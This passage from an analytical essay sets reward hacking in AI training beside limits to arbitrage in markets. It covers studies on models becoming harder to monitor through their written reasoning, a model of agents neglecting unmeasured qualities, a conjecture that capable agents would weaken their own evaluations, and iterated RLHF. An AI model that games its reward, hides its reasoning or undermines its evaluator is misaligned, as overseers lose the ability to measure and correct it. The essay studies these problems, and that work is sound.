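Detection may also become harder for reasons unrelated to any penalty. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. The study uses these two abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and predicts that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as they scale. The UK's AI Security Institute reaches a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are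 becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of unreleased models.

Under the inequality, a lower detection rate requires a larger fine or a higher reward for honest work. If honest work earns 0.2 and the detection rate falls from 40% to 20%, the fine has to rise from 1 to 3 to keep exploits unprofitable. If the fine stays at 1, honest work has to earn 0.6.

### Qualities that nobody measures

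An agent can also raise its score by neglecting the parts of a job that nobody checks, without doing anything a monitor would flag. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees in 1991. If an employer rewards only the tasks that are easy to measure, employees put less effort into the others. For example, teachers who are paid by test results may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. Sometimes the employer does better by weakening the incentive on the measured task.

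Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI. A task has N different qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and an evaluation measures K of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N. The designer gives each quality a weight w, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a weight r. The agent behaves as if the weights were

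measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the score drives behaviour instead of the designer's goal. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities then get less effort than the designer would choose, or at best the same amount if the ideal effort is zero.

In a simple example, two qualities are equally important, but only one is measured. Both have a weight of 1, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the best split of effort is 50–50. At λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the other, so it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality, and total quality falls by about 5%. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99% of its effort on the measured quality, and total quality falls by about 23%.

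The same example shows a mistake in one of the paper's corollaries, which states that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever r is below w. With r at 0.9 and λ at 0.5, the measured quality still gets 78% of the effort, because only relative weights matter and the unmeasured quality's weight is much lower.

#### More tools, less coverage

The second result concerns agents with many tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter and an email account. Each tool adds at least one quality, namely whether the agent used it correctly. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed fraction α of tool pairs also interact, and each interacting pair adds another quality. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

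T + α · T(T − 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. If each quality costs at least a fixed amount to evaluate and the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the measured share falls toward zero. Suppose that half of all pairs interact and developers can afford to evaluate two qualities per tool. They can cover at most 62% of the qualities with 10 tools, 8% with 100 tools and 0.8% with 1,000.

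This conclusion depends heavily on α staying constant. If each tool interacts with only 10 others, the number of qualities is 6T, so two evaluations per tool cover a third of them however many tools there are. Software engineers often limit interactions between components for similar reasons. Evaluating a quality could also take fewer resources, for instance if AI systems write the tests.

A larger problem is how the model counts coverage. One check of the final result can depend on every tool the agent used, so it can catch many bad interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single score measures only one dimension and leaves the others uncontrolled. But the designer's own weighted total of all the qualities is also a single score, and maximizing it would cause no distortion. The proof covers only evaluations that ignore some qualities completely, not every evaluation that returns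 few numbers. Real end-to-end scores usually lie between that case and the designer's total.

Lower coverage also does not always mean greater harm. In Wang and Huang's model, the loss can shrink, although they state that reward hacking increases without bound as tools multiply. The table extends the square-root example to many equally important qualities and gives the loss in total quality compared with the best use of effort.

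| Share of qualities measured | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 23% | 29% |
| 10% | 4% | 42% | 66% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 23% | 80% |

When the evaluation measures only a few qualities, the agent puts little of its effort into them unless the score almost completely determines its behaviour. At λ = 0.5, the designer's goal still guides most of the agent's work, and lower coverage reduces the distortion. At λ = 0.99, lower coverage does great damage, though the loss eventually starts to shrink as coverage falls further. The danger from adding tools therefore depends on how strongly training has tied the agent to its score.

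Wang and Huang report no experiments. They propose varying the number of tools given to the same model and measuring the qualities its evaluation leaves out, which would test the coverage argument directly.

#### A conjecture about attacking the evaluator

In both of these results, the evaluation stays fixed. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a capable enough agent would start to weaken it by spending some effort making its work harder to assess. An agent with little capacity gains more by working on the task. As capacity grows, each extra unit of work adds less, until the agent gains more by weakening the evaluation. Above that threshold, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off.

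They have not proved this. The argument assumes that the payoff from weakening the evaluation grows with capability, and it leaves open whether the balance between payoff and cost shifts only once. It also makes the milder assumption that evaluations become less informative as agents become more capable, even if the agents do nothing to cause this. The findings of Pachocki and AISI are consistent with this, but they concern how well monitors can follow a model, not whether a model would benefit from attacking them.

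The conjecture also leaves out punishment, so an agent that weakens the evaluation loses only the work it could have done instead. If overseers sometimes caught and penalized such attempts, the threshold would be higher. How much higher would depend on whether detection kept pace with the agent's capability.

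## Visible mispricings that traders leave alone

In financial markets, the flaw is a wrong price and the exploit is a trade that profits from it. Economists can often estimate both the gain from such a trade and its cost, which AI researchers can rarely do for an exploit. The clearest cases are when one asset sells at two prices at the same time, because at least one of the prices is wrong whatever the asset is worth.

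### Palm and 3Com

3Com sold computer networking equipment and also owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On March 2, 2000, it sold about 5% of Palm to the public and said that it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, describe what happened next. Each 3Com share carried a claim to 1.525 Palm shares. Palm closed its first day at $95.06 and 3Com closed at $81.81. The claim was therefore worth

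1.525 × $95.06 ≈ $145

which valued the rest of 3Com at about −$63 a share, or −$22 billion in total. Yet the rest of 3Com was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers explained the discrepancy the next day, and it still lasted for more than two months.

On paper, a trader could profit by buying a 3Com share, borrowing 1.525 Palm shares, and selling them short. When 3Com hands out its Palm shares, the trader uses them to repay the loan. Palm's price in the meantime doesn't affect the result, because the trader receives as many Palm shares as they owe. The short sale brings in $145, the 3Com share costs $82, and the trader still owns a piece of the rest of 3Com.

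Palm shares were hard to borrow. Only about one in 20 was in public hands, and the brokers and institutions that controlled many of those had generally agreed not to lend them right after the offering. Small investors held others in accounts that brokers could not easily lend from. 3Com could not readily lend the remaining 95%. It had not registered those shares for public trading, and lending them might have breached its directors' duties or caused the company to lose a tax exemption.

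Shares reached short sellers slowly. At the first count after the offering, short sales were 19.4% of the publicly traded shares. A month later they were 44.9%, and by mid-July 147.6%. The figure can exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again.

The highest borrowing fee that Lamont and Thaler cite for Palm is 35% a year, in July 2000. On a short position of $145, five months at that rate comes to about $21, a third of the $63 gain, so the fee alone doesn't explain why traders left the gap open. At first, many of them probably could not borrow the shares at any price. Those who could had to put up more collateral if Palm rose, and the lender could demand the shares back at any time.

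Option prices give a fuller measure of the cost of shorting. A trader can imitate a short sale by buying a put option (the right to sell at a set price), selling a call option (the right to buy at that price), and borrowing cash. The payoff is the same, but the trader receives less money at the start, and the shortfall measures that cost. The figures for March 17, when Palm traded at $55.25, were as follows:

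| Options expire in | Proceeds per Palm share | Shortfall per Palm share | Shortfall per 3Com share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | $47.55 | $7.70 | $11.74 |
| August | $43.57 | $11.68 | $17.81 |
| November | $39.12 | $16.13 | $24.60 |

By then the implied value of the rest of 3Com had risen to −$16.26 a share. 3Com planned to distribute the Palm shares about six months after the offering, so a trader had to expect to wait until September. Shorting Palm even through August cost about $1.55 more than the $16.26 gap. This comparison treats the rest of 3Com as worthless. A trader who counted its cash would still have found the trade attractive, but it was no longer close to a sure thing.

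Lamont and Thaler repeated the calculation for every week until the distribution, and the margin was positive in all but one. Lamont personally traded on the few exceptions they found, in Palm and a similar case, and made money. But too few options changed hands for anyone to have done this on a large scale.

The paper's annual rate of 147% for the November shortfall looks wrong. A shortfall of 29% over eight months compounds to about 47% a year. That is much closer to the 35% borrowing fee, so for a long wait the costs beyond the fee were smaller than the paper suggests. The May options do imply an annual rate of about 119%.

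The gap closed in early May. On the 47th trading day, 3Com announced that it had tax approval and a date for the distribution, and the next day the implied value of the rest of the company was positive. Someone who had shorted using the May options would have made money, but nobody could have counted on that in March.

Palm was one of several such cases. Lamont and Thaler found 18 offerings between 1996 and 2000 in which the parent company promised to hand out its remaining shares in the subsidiary. In six of them, all involving technology companies, market prices at some point clearly implied that the rest of the parent was worth less than zero.

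Shorting costs explain why traders did not correct Palm's price, but not why anyone paid it. The fees that owners could earn by lending their shares don't explain it either, because each lent share is sold to a new buyer, so some investors must hold shares they aren't lending. At Palm's peak, these investors held $2.5 billion of shares that they could have got more cheaply through 3Com. Lamont and Thaler conclude that many of these buyers were irrational or badly informed.

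### The no-trade band

The general rule is that a cost of trading creates a range of wrong prices that nobody can profitably correct. Take two assets, A and B, with identical payoffs, and suppose that selling A short costs c per share. If A is more expensive than B by less than c, a trader who shorts A and buys B loses money. This range of price differences is called a no-trade band, and inside it the margin,

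c − (price of A − price of B)

is positive.

In a model by Gromb and Vayanos, the price can be at the edge of the band. When other investors want to buy more of A than is available, arbitrageurs must supply it by selling short, and they do so only if A's price exceeds B's by the shorting cost, c. When other investors want to sell A, arbitrageurs buy it, and the two prices are equal. A shorting cost therefore allows an asset to be too expensive but not too cheap.

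If B is only an imperfect substitute for A, arbitrageurs also take on risk. With excess demand u for asset A, its price becomes

expected payoff + ασ²(1 − ρ²)u + c

where σ² is the variance of A's payoff, ρ is its correlation with B's, and α is how strongly the arbitrageurs dislike risk. Doubling the excess demand doubles the risk term and leaves c unchanged. With perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the risk term disappears.

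On Palm's first day of trading, buying a Palm share through 3Com cost $53.65 ($81.81 divided by 1.525), and buying one directly cost $41 more. If traders could have borrowed a Palm share for less than $41 in total, the gap should have narrowed. For a trader who cannot borrow the shares at all, c is infinite and the band has no upper limit.

The width of the band also depends on how long the gap takes to close. A borrowing fee of 35% a year costs about 3% of the share price if the gap closes in a month and 35% if it takes a year, so a trader who doesn't know when the gap will close can't work out c in advance.

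### Waiting for a gap to close

*Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets* (Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford, 2002) examined 82 cases like Palm's between 1985 and 2000, in which a company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In about 30% of them, the link between the parent and the subsidiary was broken before the gap closed.

Takeovers were the usual reason. In November 1999, for instance, Cordant Technologies owned most of Howmet, and its stake was worth more than Cordant itself. Cordant then offered to buy the rest of Howmet, and Howmet's price jumped. A trader who owned Cordant and had shorted Howmet would have lost 25% in a day. In some other cases, the parent had borrowed against its shares in the subsidiary, and the lenders took them when it went bankrupt.

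The average wait until a gap closed or some event ended the trade was 236 days, the median was 92 and the longest was 2,796. A trade that earned an annualized 47% over the median wait would have earned an annualized 238% if the wait had been at the 25th percentile and 14% if it had been at the 75th. Even when the gap eventually closed, at least a tenth of trades earned less than a risk-free investment.

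A trader could also lose money on a mispricing they had correctly identified. In December 1998, Creative Computers sold a fifth of its online auction business, Ubid, and promised to distribute the rest six months later. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that a trader would have lost nearly everything by buying Creative and shorting Ubid on December 9, borrowing as much as US rules allowed, and selling part of the position whenever the broker demanded more collateral.

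| Date | Implied value of the rest of Creative | Trader's loss |
|---|---|---|
| December 9 | −$28 million | – |
| December 18 | −$94 million | 26% since December 9 |
| December 21 | −$254 million | 84% in one day |
| December 22 | −$505 million | 91% in one day |
| December 23 | −$766 million | 63% in one day |

From that point the prices converged, and Creative distributed the Ubid shares in June as promised. The money the trader had left on December 23 grew by 150%, but the trader still lost 99% overall on a trade that had offered a return of about 45%.

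A more cautious trader could have come out ahead by holding extra collateral, but only slightly. When Mitchell and colleagues set aside enough to avoid every forced sale in their sample, average returns were barely above the risk-free rate. Spreading the money across these trades and other investments worked much better, so the risk of a forced sale mainly deters traders who specialize in them.

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Lamont and Thaler about which friction mattered most. In lending records from a large broker, the lowest interest rate that short sellers received on their sale proceeds was typically around 1%, which was worse than usual but not ruinous. And when companies announced tax approval or a distribution date, most of the remaining mispricing disappeared within days, though the shares were no easier to borrow. Mitchell and colleagues therefore blame uncertainty, because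 only about 80 cases had occurred in 16 years, too few for anyone to know how often such trades fail.

This is a discovery cost. A fund has to study these situations before it can trade them safely, and it can spread the expense over only a few small trades a year.

The two explanations overlap because an announced date removes uncertainty and also limits how long short sellers will have to pay the borrowing fee, which lowers the total cost of the trade. The sudden closing of the gap does not show which effect was larger.

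### Arbitrage with other people's money

The trader in Ubid had to sell because of a broker's rules. Shleifer and Vishny modelled a related problem, in which investors withdraw money from a fund after it loses. The model has three periods and one asset, whose true value V is 1. Arbitrage funds know this value. Other investors are too pessimistic and spend S less on the asset than it is worth. With one unit for sale, the price equals the total amount that everyone spends:

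p = V − S + F

where F is the amount that the funds invest. In period 3 everyone learns the true value and the price returns to 1, so a fund that buys below 1 and holds on is certain to profit.

In their numerical example, S is 0.3 in period 1 and the funds have 0.2 to invest. If they invest all of it, the price is 0.9. In period 2 the pessimism either vanishes or deepens to 0.4. If it deepens, the funds lose money, and the amount they have left is

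F₂ = F₁ · [ 1 − a(1 − p₂/p₁) ]

The term 1 − p₂/p₁ is the fund's fractional loss, and the parameter a measures how investors respond to it. At a = 0, they replace the loss. At a = 1, they neither add nor withdraw money, and above 1 they withdraw some. Combining the two formulas gives the price in period 2.

| a | Price in period 2 | Money in the funds | Share of the asset they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
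| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0.771 | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| 1.2 | 0.764 | 0.164 | 21.4% |
| 2 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0 | 0% |

Shleifer and Vishny use a = 1.2. The price then falls from 0.9 to 0.764. The funds lose 15%, and withdrawals bring the drop in their money to 18%. The asset is now 0.236 below its true value instead of 0.1, so each unit offers more than twice the profit. Yet the funds hold less than the 22.2% of it they held in period 1.

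At this value of a, the losses lower the price more than the withdrawals do. If investors had replaced the lost money, the price would have been 0.8. Losses alone bring it down to 0.771, and withdrawals lower it by less than another 0.01. The effect of withdrawals is much larger when investors are quicker to leave. At a = 3 they take out everything, and the price is the same as if the funds did not exist.

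If the funds think deeper pessimism has a probability above 35%, they keep some cash in reserve. At 50%, they invest only 0.174 in period 1, and the price starts at 0.874 instead of 0.9, so the fear of a larger mispricing makes the first one worse. But once the probability exceeds 39%, the reserve lets the funds buy more in period 2 instead of selling. In this example, the funds reduce their positions when the mispricing is largest only if they had considered such a mispricing fairly unlikely.

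Some funds restrict withdrawals, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that investors dislike such restrictions and that lenders can usually demand their money back anyway. They add that outsiders with fresh money rarely know a specialized market well enough to step in at short notice when others have to sell. *Slow Moving Capital* (Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino, 2007) describes this problem in the market for convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Hedge funds had to sell these bonds around the collapse of the fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and again when investors withdrew money in 2005, and new capital took months to arrive.

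### Hedge funds in the technology bubble and the financial crisis

Palm went public in the month that technology stocks peaked. *Empirical Asset Pricing*, a set of lecture notes by Franzoni (2026), recounts what Brunnermeier and Nagel found in the public filings of two well-known hedge fund managers who had taken opposite positions on those stocks. Tiger refused to hold overpriced technology stocks and had none by June 1999. It then fell behind the market, and investor withdrawals led it to liquidate in March 2000, just as prices began to fall. Soros bought technology stocks aggressively, especially after June 1999, and attracted new money.

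Hedge funds as a group behaved more like Soros. Until the peak, expensive technology stocks made up a larger share of their portfolios than of the market. The filings do not list short positions, so some funds might have been shorting the same stocks, but Brunnermeier and Nagel found no sign that they were.

One explanation, from Abreu and Brunnermeier, is that no single fund can bring down a bubble. A fund that sells before the others bears the cost of waiting and misses the remaining rise, so it may do better to go along with the error for a while. In the Palm case, traders stayed out because the trade was too expensive, whereas here some of the best-informed traders added to the mispricing.

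The pattern of forced sales is clearer in the financial crisis. Ben-David, Franzoni and Moussawi found that hedge funds cut their US stock holdings by 12% in the second half of 2007 and by 31% in the second half of 2008. In their regressions, investor withdrawals accounted for about 43% of the selling, and withdrawals and leverage together accounted for 78%. These percentages are estimates because the researchers could not observe each fund's borrowing over time.

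The funds also closed short positions, so they had not simply become pessimistic about stocks. They stopped supporting stocks they considered cheap and stopped selling ones they considered expensive, both of which would tend to make prices less accurate. Mutual funds, which borrow little and had fewer withdrawals, barely sold at all.

### A friction set by regulation

Since 2008, the currency market, one of the largest in the world, has had mispricings that traders could exploit safely within a week, even though none of these frictions should matter for such trades.

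A bank can earn interest on dollars in two ways. It can lend them directly, or it can exchange them for another currency, lend that, and sign a contract today that fixes the exchange rate for converting the money back. Both routes begin and end with dollars and carry no exchange-rate risk, so they should pay the same. This rule is called covered interest parity.

Suppose a bank can borrow dollars for a year at 1% and earn 1.25% by converting them to yen, lending the yen and converting back at a rate agreed in advance. The gap of 0.25 percentage points, or 25 basis points, earns the bank $250,000 on $100 million. If banks could expand without limit, they would repeat the trade until the gap closed.

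Before the financial crisis the gaps were close to zero. In *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018) found that between 2010 and 2016 the gaps averaged 24 basis points for three-month trades and 27 for five-year trades, across ten major currencies. The gap for five-year trades in yen reached almost 90 basis points at the end of 2015.

Some of this could have been compensation for the risk that a borrower defaults, so Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with loans backed by collateral and with bonds that a single German state-backed lender had issued in different currencies. For several currencies, a profit of 10 to 20 basis points remained after trading costs.

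They attribute the gaps to uneven demand for dollars and to rules that make it expensive for banks to meet that demand. One such rule, the leverage ratio, requires a bank to hold capital in proportion to its total assets, however safe those assets are. Suppose a bank needs 3% capital against a currency trade, and its shareholders want a return on that capital 10 percentage points above the cost of borrowing. The trade must then earn 30 basis points to be worth doing, so a gap of 20 basis points falls inside the no-trade band.

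The timing of the gaps supports this explanation. Banks report their balance sheets at the end of each quarter. Du and colleagues found that the gap for one-month trades jumps exactly one month before that date, when new trades start to run long enough to appear in the report. The gap for one-week trades jumps one week before. Three-month trades always cross a reporting date, and their gap shows no such jump. A general shortage of dollars or a rise in default risk would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

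Evidence from individual banks supports the same conclusion. *Currency Mispricing and Dealer Balance Sheets* (Cenedese, Della Corte and Wang, 2019) used records of currency contracts that identify both parties and found that a dealer's leverage ratio affected what it charged clients for dollars. The paper used the introduction of the UK's leverage rules to help separate cause from correlation.

### Has the US relaxation narrowed the gaps?

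A recent change in US rules offers a chance to see what happens when a regulator lowers the cost of a trade. The banking subsidiaries of the largest US financial groups previously had to meet a leverage standard of 6%, according to the OCC (2025), the US regulator of national banks. The new rule sets the standard at 3% plus a buffer of up to 1% (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks*, 2025). It took effect on April 1, 2026, and banks could adopt it from January.

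If shareholders still want 10 percentage points, lowering the leverage standard from 6% to 4% cuts a trade's required return from 60 basis points to 40. That should narrow the gaps if the leverage standard was what limited these banks and they use the extra room for currency trades.

Traders expected an effect on a related gap, between the yields on US government bonds and the rates on interest-rate swaps. *Hedge funds flock to US swap spreads on SLR easing talk* (Becker, 2025) reported in March 2025 that hedge funds were betting on that gap to shrink. There is also some sign that banks have used their new capacity. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that they were holding more government bonds, according to *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026). Economists at BNP Paribas were more cautious, writing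 that even a further reform to lower the largest banks' capital surcharges would not fully remove the limits on those banks' balance sheets.

None of this shows what happened to currency gaps. If banks filled the extra room with government bonds, they may have little room left for currency trades. In a Swiss National Bank working paper published in July, Borner and Sorg (2026) still describe a persistent gap between the dollar and the Swiss franc that moves sharply around the end of each quarter. But they studied what drives the gap from day to day, not the effect of the US rule.

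It is reasonable to expect that the relaxation helped a little, but there is no good evidence yet that it did. A useful test would compare the quarter-end jumps before and after April 2026, for US banks and for foreign banks that the rule doesn't cover.

### How these costs compare with a KL penalty

The leverage rule is the closest of these frictions to a KL penalty. In both cases, a regulator or developer sets a charge that an exploit's gain must exceed to be worthwhile, and a larger error does not raise that charge. Under a KL penalty, the break-even gain depends only on β and the exploit's base probability.

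Larger mispricings often cost more to exploit. Lamont and Thaler compared Palm's mispricing with the cost of shorting its stock over 19 weeks, and the mispricing accounted for 96% of the variation in the cost. Traders were competing to borrow the same few shares, so a larger gap made borrowing more expensive. Funding limits can also tighten as a gap widens, because arbitrageurs lose money. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, arbitrageurs held less of the asset when its price was furthest from its value.

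A policy in training doesn't compete for scarce resources when it moves away from the base policy, and it doesn't lose funding when an error grows, as a trader can. With a β of 0.05, an exploit that has a base probability of one in a million and gains 0.5 in reward makes up about 2% of the best policy's output. If the reward error doubles, so that the exploit gains 1, its share rises to 99.8%. The penalty therefore protects least against the largest errors, whereas limits on arbitrage can deter traders most from exploiting the largest mispricings.

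That protection harms a market, because trading against a wrong price helps to correct it. A developer would want the protection but has to build it in. The uncertainty discount that Hahami and colleagues derived is one attempt, but the discount grows with the error only if larger errors also produce more disagreement among reward models.

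## Whether exploiting a flaw makes it disappear

Buying an underpriced asset raises its price, so each purchase leaves less profit for the next. A frozen reward model, one that nobody retrains during the run, has no such feedback, so an exploit gets the same score however many times it is repeated.

Suppose an asset is worth M more than its price, trading costs c per unit, and each purchase raises the price by a fixed amount. A single trader stops well before the gap closes, because buying more would raise the price of the whole position. If n traders compete, and each decides how much to buy given what the others are buying, the remaining gap is

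c + (M − c)/(n + 1)

With a price gap of 10 and a trading cost of 1, one trader leaves a gap of 5.5, nine traders leave 1.9, and a very large number leave barely more than 1. As more traders compete, the gap shrinks toward the trading cost, at which point exploiting it is no longer profitable.

In training, GRPO stops reinforcing an exploit once every answer in a group uses it. But by then the policy mostly uses the exploit, and nothing pushes it back toward doing the task as intended.

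### Why some mispricing has to remain

If prices were always right, nobody could earn anything by checking them, so people would stop checking and prices would soon be wrong. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concluded that when information is costly, a market must settle at what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

In their model, part of an asset's future return is knowable, and traders can learn it by paying a cost c. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price and reveals some of the news to everyone else. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when informed and uninformed traders do equally well after the cost. At that point, the share of the knowable variation that the price fails to reveal is

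(e^(2ac) − 1)/n

where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by that of the unknowable part. If the two parts vary equally and ac is 0.05, the price misses about 10.5% of what traders could know. Halving the cost reduces that to 5.1%. The share reaches zero only if information is free.

The formula does not include random buying and selling by other investors. More random trading makes it harder to infer information from the price, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders pay for it. In the model these effects cancel exactly, as long as some traders remain uninformed. Without any random trading, the price would reveal all the informed traders' information, so nobody would pay for it and the market would have no equilibrium.

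In a market, profits from the remaining mispricing cover traders' search costs. An exploit in AI training doesn't have to earn back the cost of finding it, because the developer has already bought the computation.

### What publication did to stock market anomalies

Researchers can use finance journals to measure how knowledge of a mispricing affects it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict stock returns, such as a company's size or recent changes in its stock price. For each one, they typically simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest.

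| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated decline |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 0.582% | – |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.

Some of the original returns were luck, because researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that worked. The returns due to luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends, even if the paper has not yet appeared. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, and attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publication. This is a lower bound because some traders probably read drafts and acted before publication.

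But the 32 points are the difference between an earlier and a later period, so they may include changes that publication didn't cause. On average, 56 months passed between the end of a sample and publication. Trading got cheaper over these decades, which would have reduced returns even without publication. When McLean and Pontiff controlled for conditions in each calendar month, the declines became 31% before publication and 53% after, which leaves a publication effect of about 22 points.

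The timing also makes it harder to rule out causes other than trading. Returns stayed near their pre-publication level for two years after a paper appeared and dropped further in the third, though traders may need that long to test a strategy and raise money for it.

Other evidence suggests more directly that trading reduced the returns. After a predictor was published, short sellers increased their bets against stocks that were overpriced according to the predictor, relative to underpriced ones. More of the return also remained in stocks that were costly to trade, such as small stocks that are hard to trade.

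#### Did traders need the papers?

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared published predictors with ones that a computer had found by brute force. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and selected those that had predicted returns in the same sample periods as the published studies. After those periods, returns fell to 53% of their earlier level for the published predictors and 51% for the computer-generated ones.

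If predictors that never appeared in a paper decline almost as much as published ones, publication may not be the main cause. But traders can search company accounts too, and many of the strongest ratios concerned themes that academics also wrote about, such as investment and share issuance. So the result is a better argument against publication as the cause of the decline than against trading.

A further test in the same paper helps to show whether returns fell because of trading or because the early results were luck. Chen and colleagues took the 20 groups of ratios with the strongest results from 1963 to 1980. Their average return did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but then dropped to about 40% of its original level. If the early results had been luck, returns should have fallen from 1981, right after the period used to choose the groups. A decline that starts more than 20 years later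 fits better with cheaper trading, the spread of the internet, or more traders using the same data.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that a predictor's publication year explained 30% of the variation in how much its risk-adjusted performance declined. Signs of overfitting, such as sensitivity to a few extreme values, explained another 15%, and measures related to arbitrage added little. But the effect of publication year could reflect either arbitrage or overfitting, because predictors published later faced more competition from traders and also followed more failed attempts to find one.

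*Anomalies Across the Globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) tracked 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Traders everywhere can read the same journals, so knowing about a mispricing was evidently not enough to remove it. Jacobs and Müller suspect that barriers to arbitrage kept traders in other markets from exploiting the anomalies.

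Anomaly returns have fallen far in stocks that are cheap to trade. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that among large US stocks after 2005, the median anomaly earned only about 7 basis points, and a third of the anomalies did not earn a positive return. It attributes the decline to both publication and cheaper trading.

### A race that left the flaw in place

Faster trading did not shrink every profit. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that both track the same index of US shares. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour or a minute, but in 2011 the correlation over a single millisecond was below 0.01. When the futures price jumped, the fund's price lagged briefly, so the fastest trader could buy the fund at the old price.

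Between 2005 and 2011, traders spent heavily to become faster, and the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds to 7. One firm spent an estimated $300 million on a cable between Chicago and New York that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete. Yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit throughout. Opportunities arose about a thousand times a day and were worth around $75 million a year. Their number rose and fell with market volatility, not with traders' speed.

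The profit persisted because it came from the exchange's rules. An exchange processes orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. After news breaks, firms that have offered to sell at the old price try to withdraw their offers, while others try to buy before they can. One message has to arrive first, even if everyone saw the news at the same moment. The profit from each race depends on how far the price has jumped, so a faster trader wins more often but doesn't reduce the amount to be won. Each gap between the old and new price closes within milliseconds, and the next piece of news creates another.

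Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for an interval, such as one second, and then executing them together at a single price. A one-millisecond lead would then matter only for news that arrives in the last millisecond of the interval, so it would be worth about a thousandth as much. Traders who saw the same news would also have to outbid each other, which would reduce the profit further.

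Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured the whole race in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market data record only successful orders, but these messages included failed attempts, so the researchers could identify the losers of each race. A typical large British stock had 537 races a day. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made about £2 on average. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had arrived slightly after the first loser's, because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

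Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these large stocks, and six firms won 82% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, though they extrapolated that figure from one exchange. Firms that post offers to trade recover their losses by charging other investors more. According to the study, eliminating the races would reduce what investors pay to trade by 17%.

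### Retraining the reward model

AI developers can also change the rules that create an exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward, which developers fix by changing what they reward, from flaws in the environment, which they fix by removing bugs or enforcing constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Retraining a reward model repairs the reward and locking the test files repairs the environment, while rewriting a weak test partly repairs both.

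In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model on them, and optimize the policy again. This is the closest counterpart to a price adjustment because nobody has to identify the exploit. If the policy has learned to write long, empty answers, labelers only have to prefer other answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold model took the place of the labelers and compared answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the policy could change a lot.

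In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

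Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results. But the pooled dataset was also four times as large by the end, so some of the gain may have come from having more data rather than from the new answers. A better test is the version that trained each reward model only on the latest comparisons, because it had no more data in the fourth round than in the first. It also avoided the collapse, which suggests that comparing the policy's own recent answers corrects errors, though this version had only four random seeds, compared with eight for the others. Pooling probably helps further because a reward model trained only on the newest answers can lose what it learned from earlier comparisons.

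Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Policies that restarted from the base policy did best. Those that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then their answers varied so little that the corrected reward model had few better ones to reinforce. Unlike a market price, which can recover as soon as traders start buying, a policy may keep behavior it learned from an old reward.

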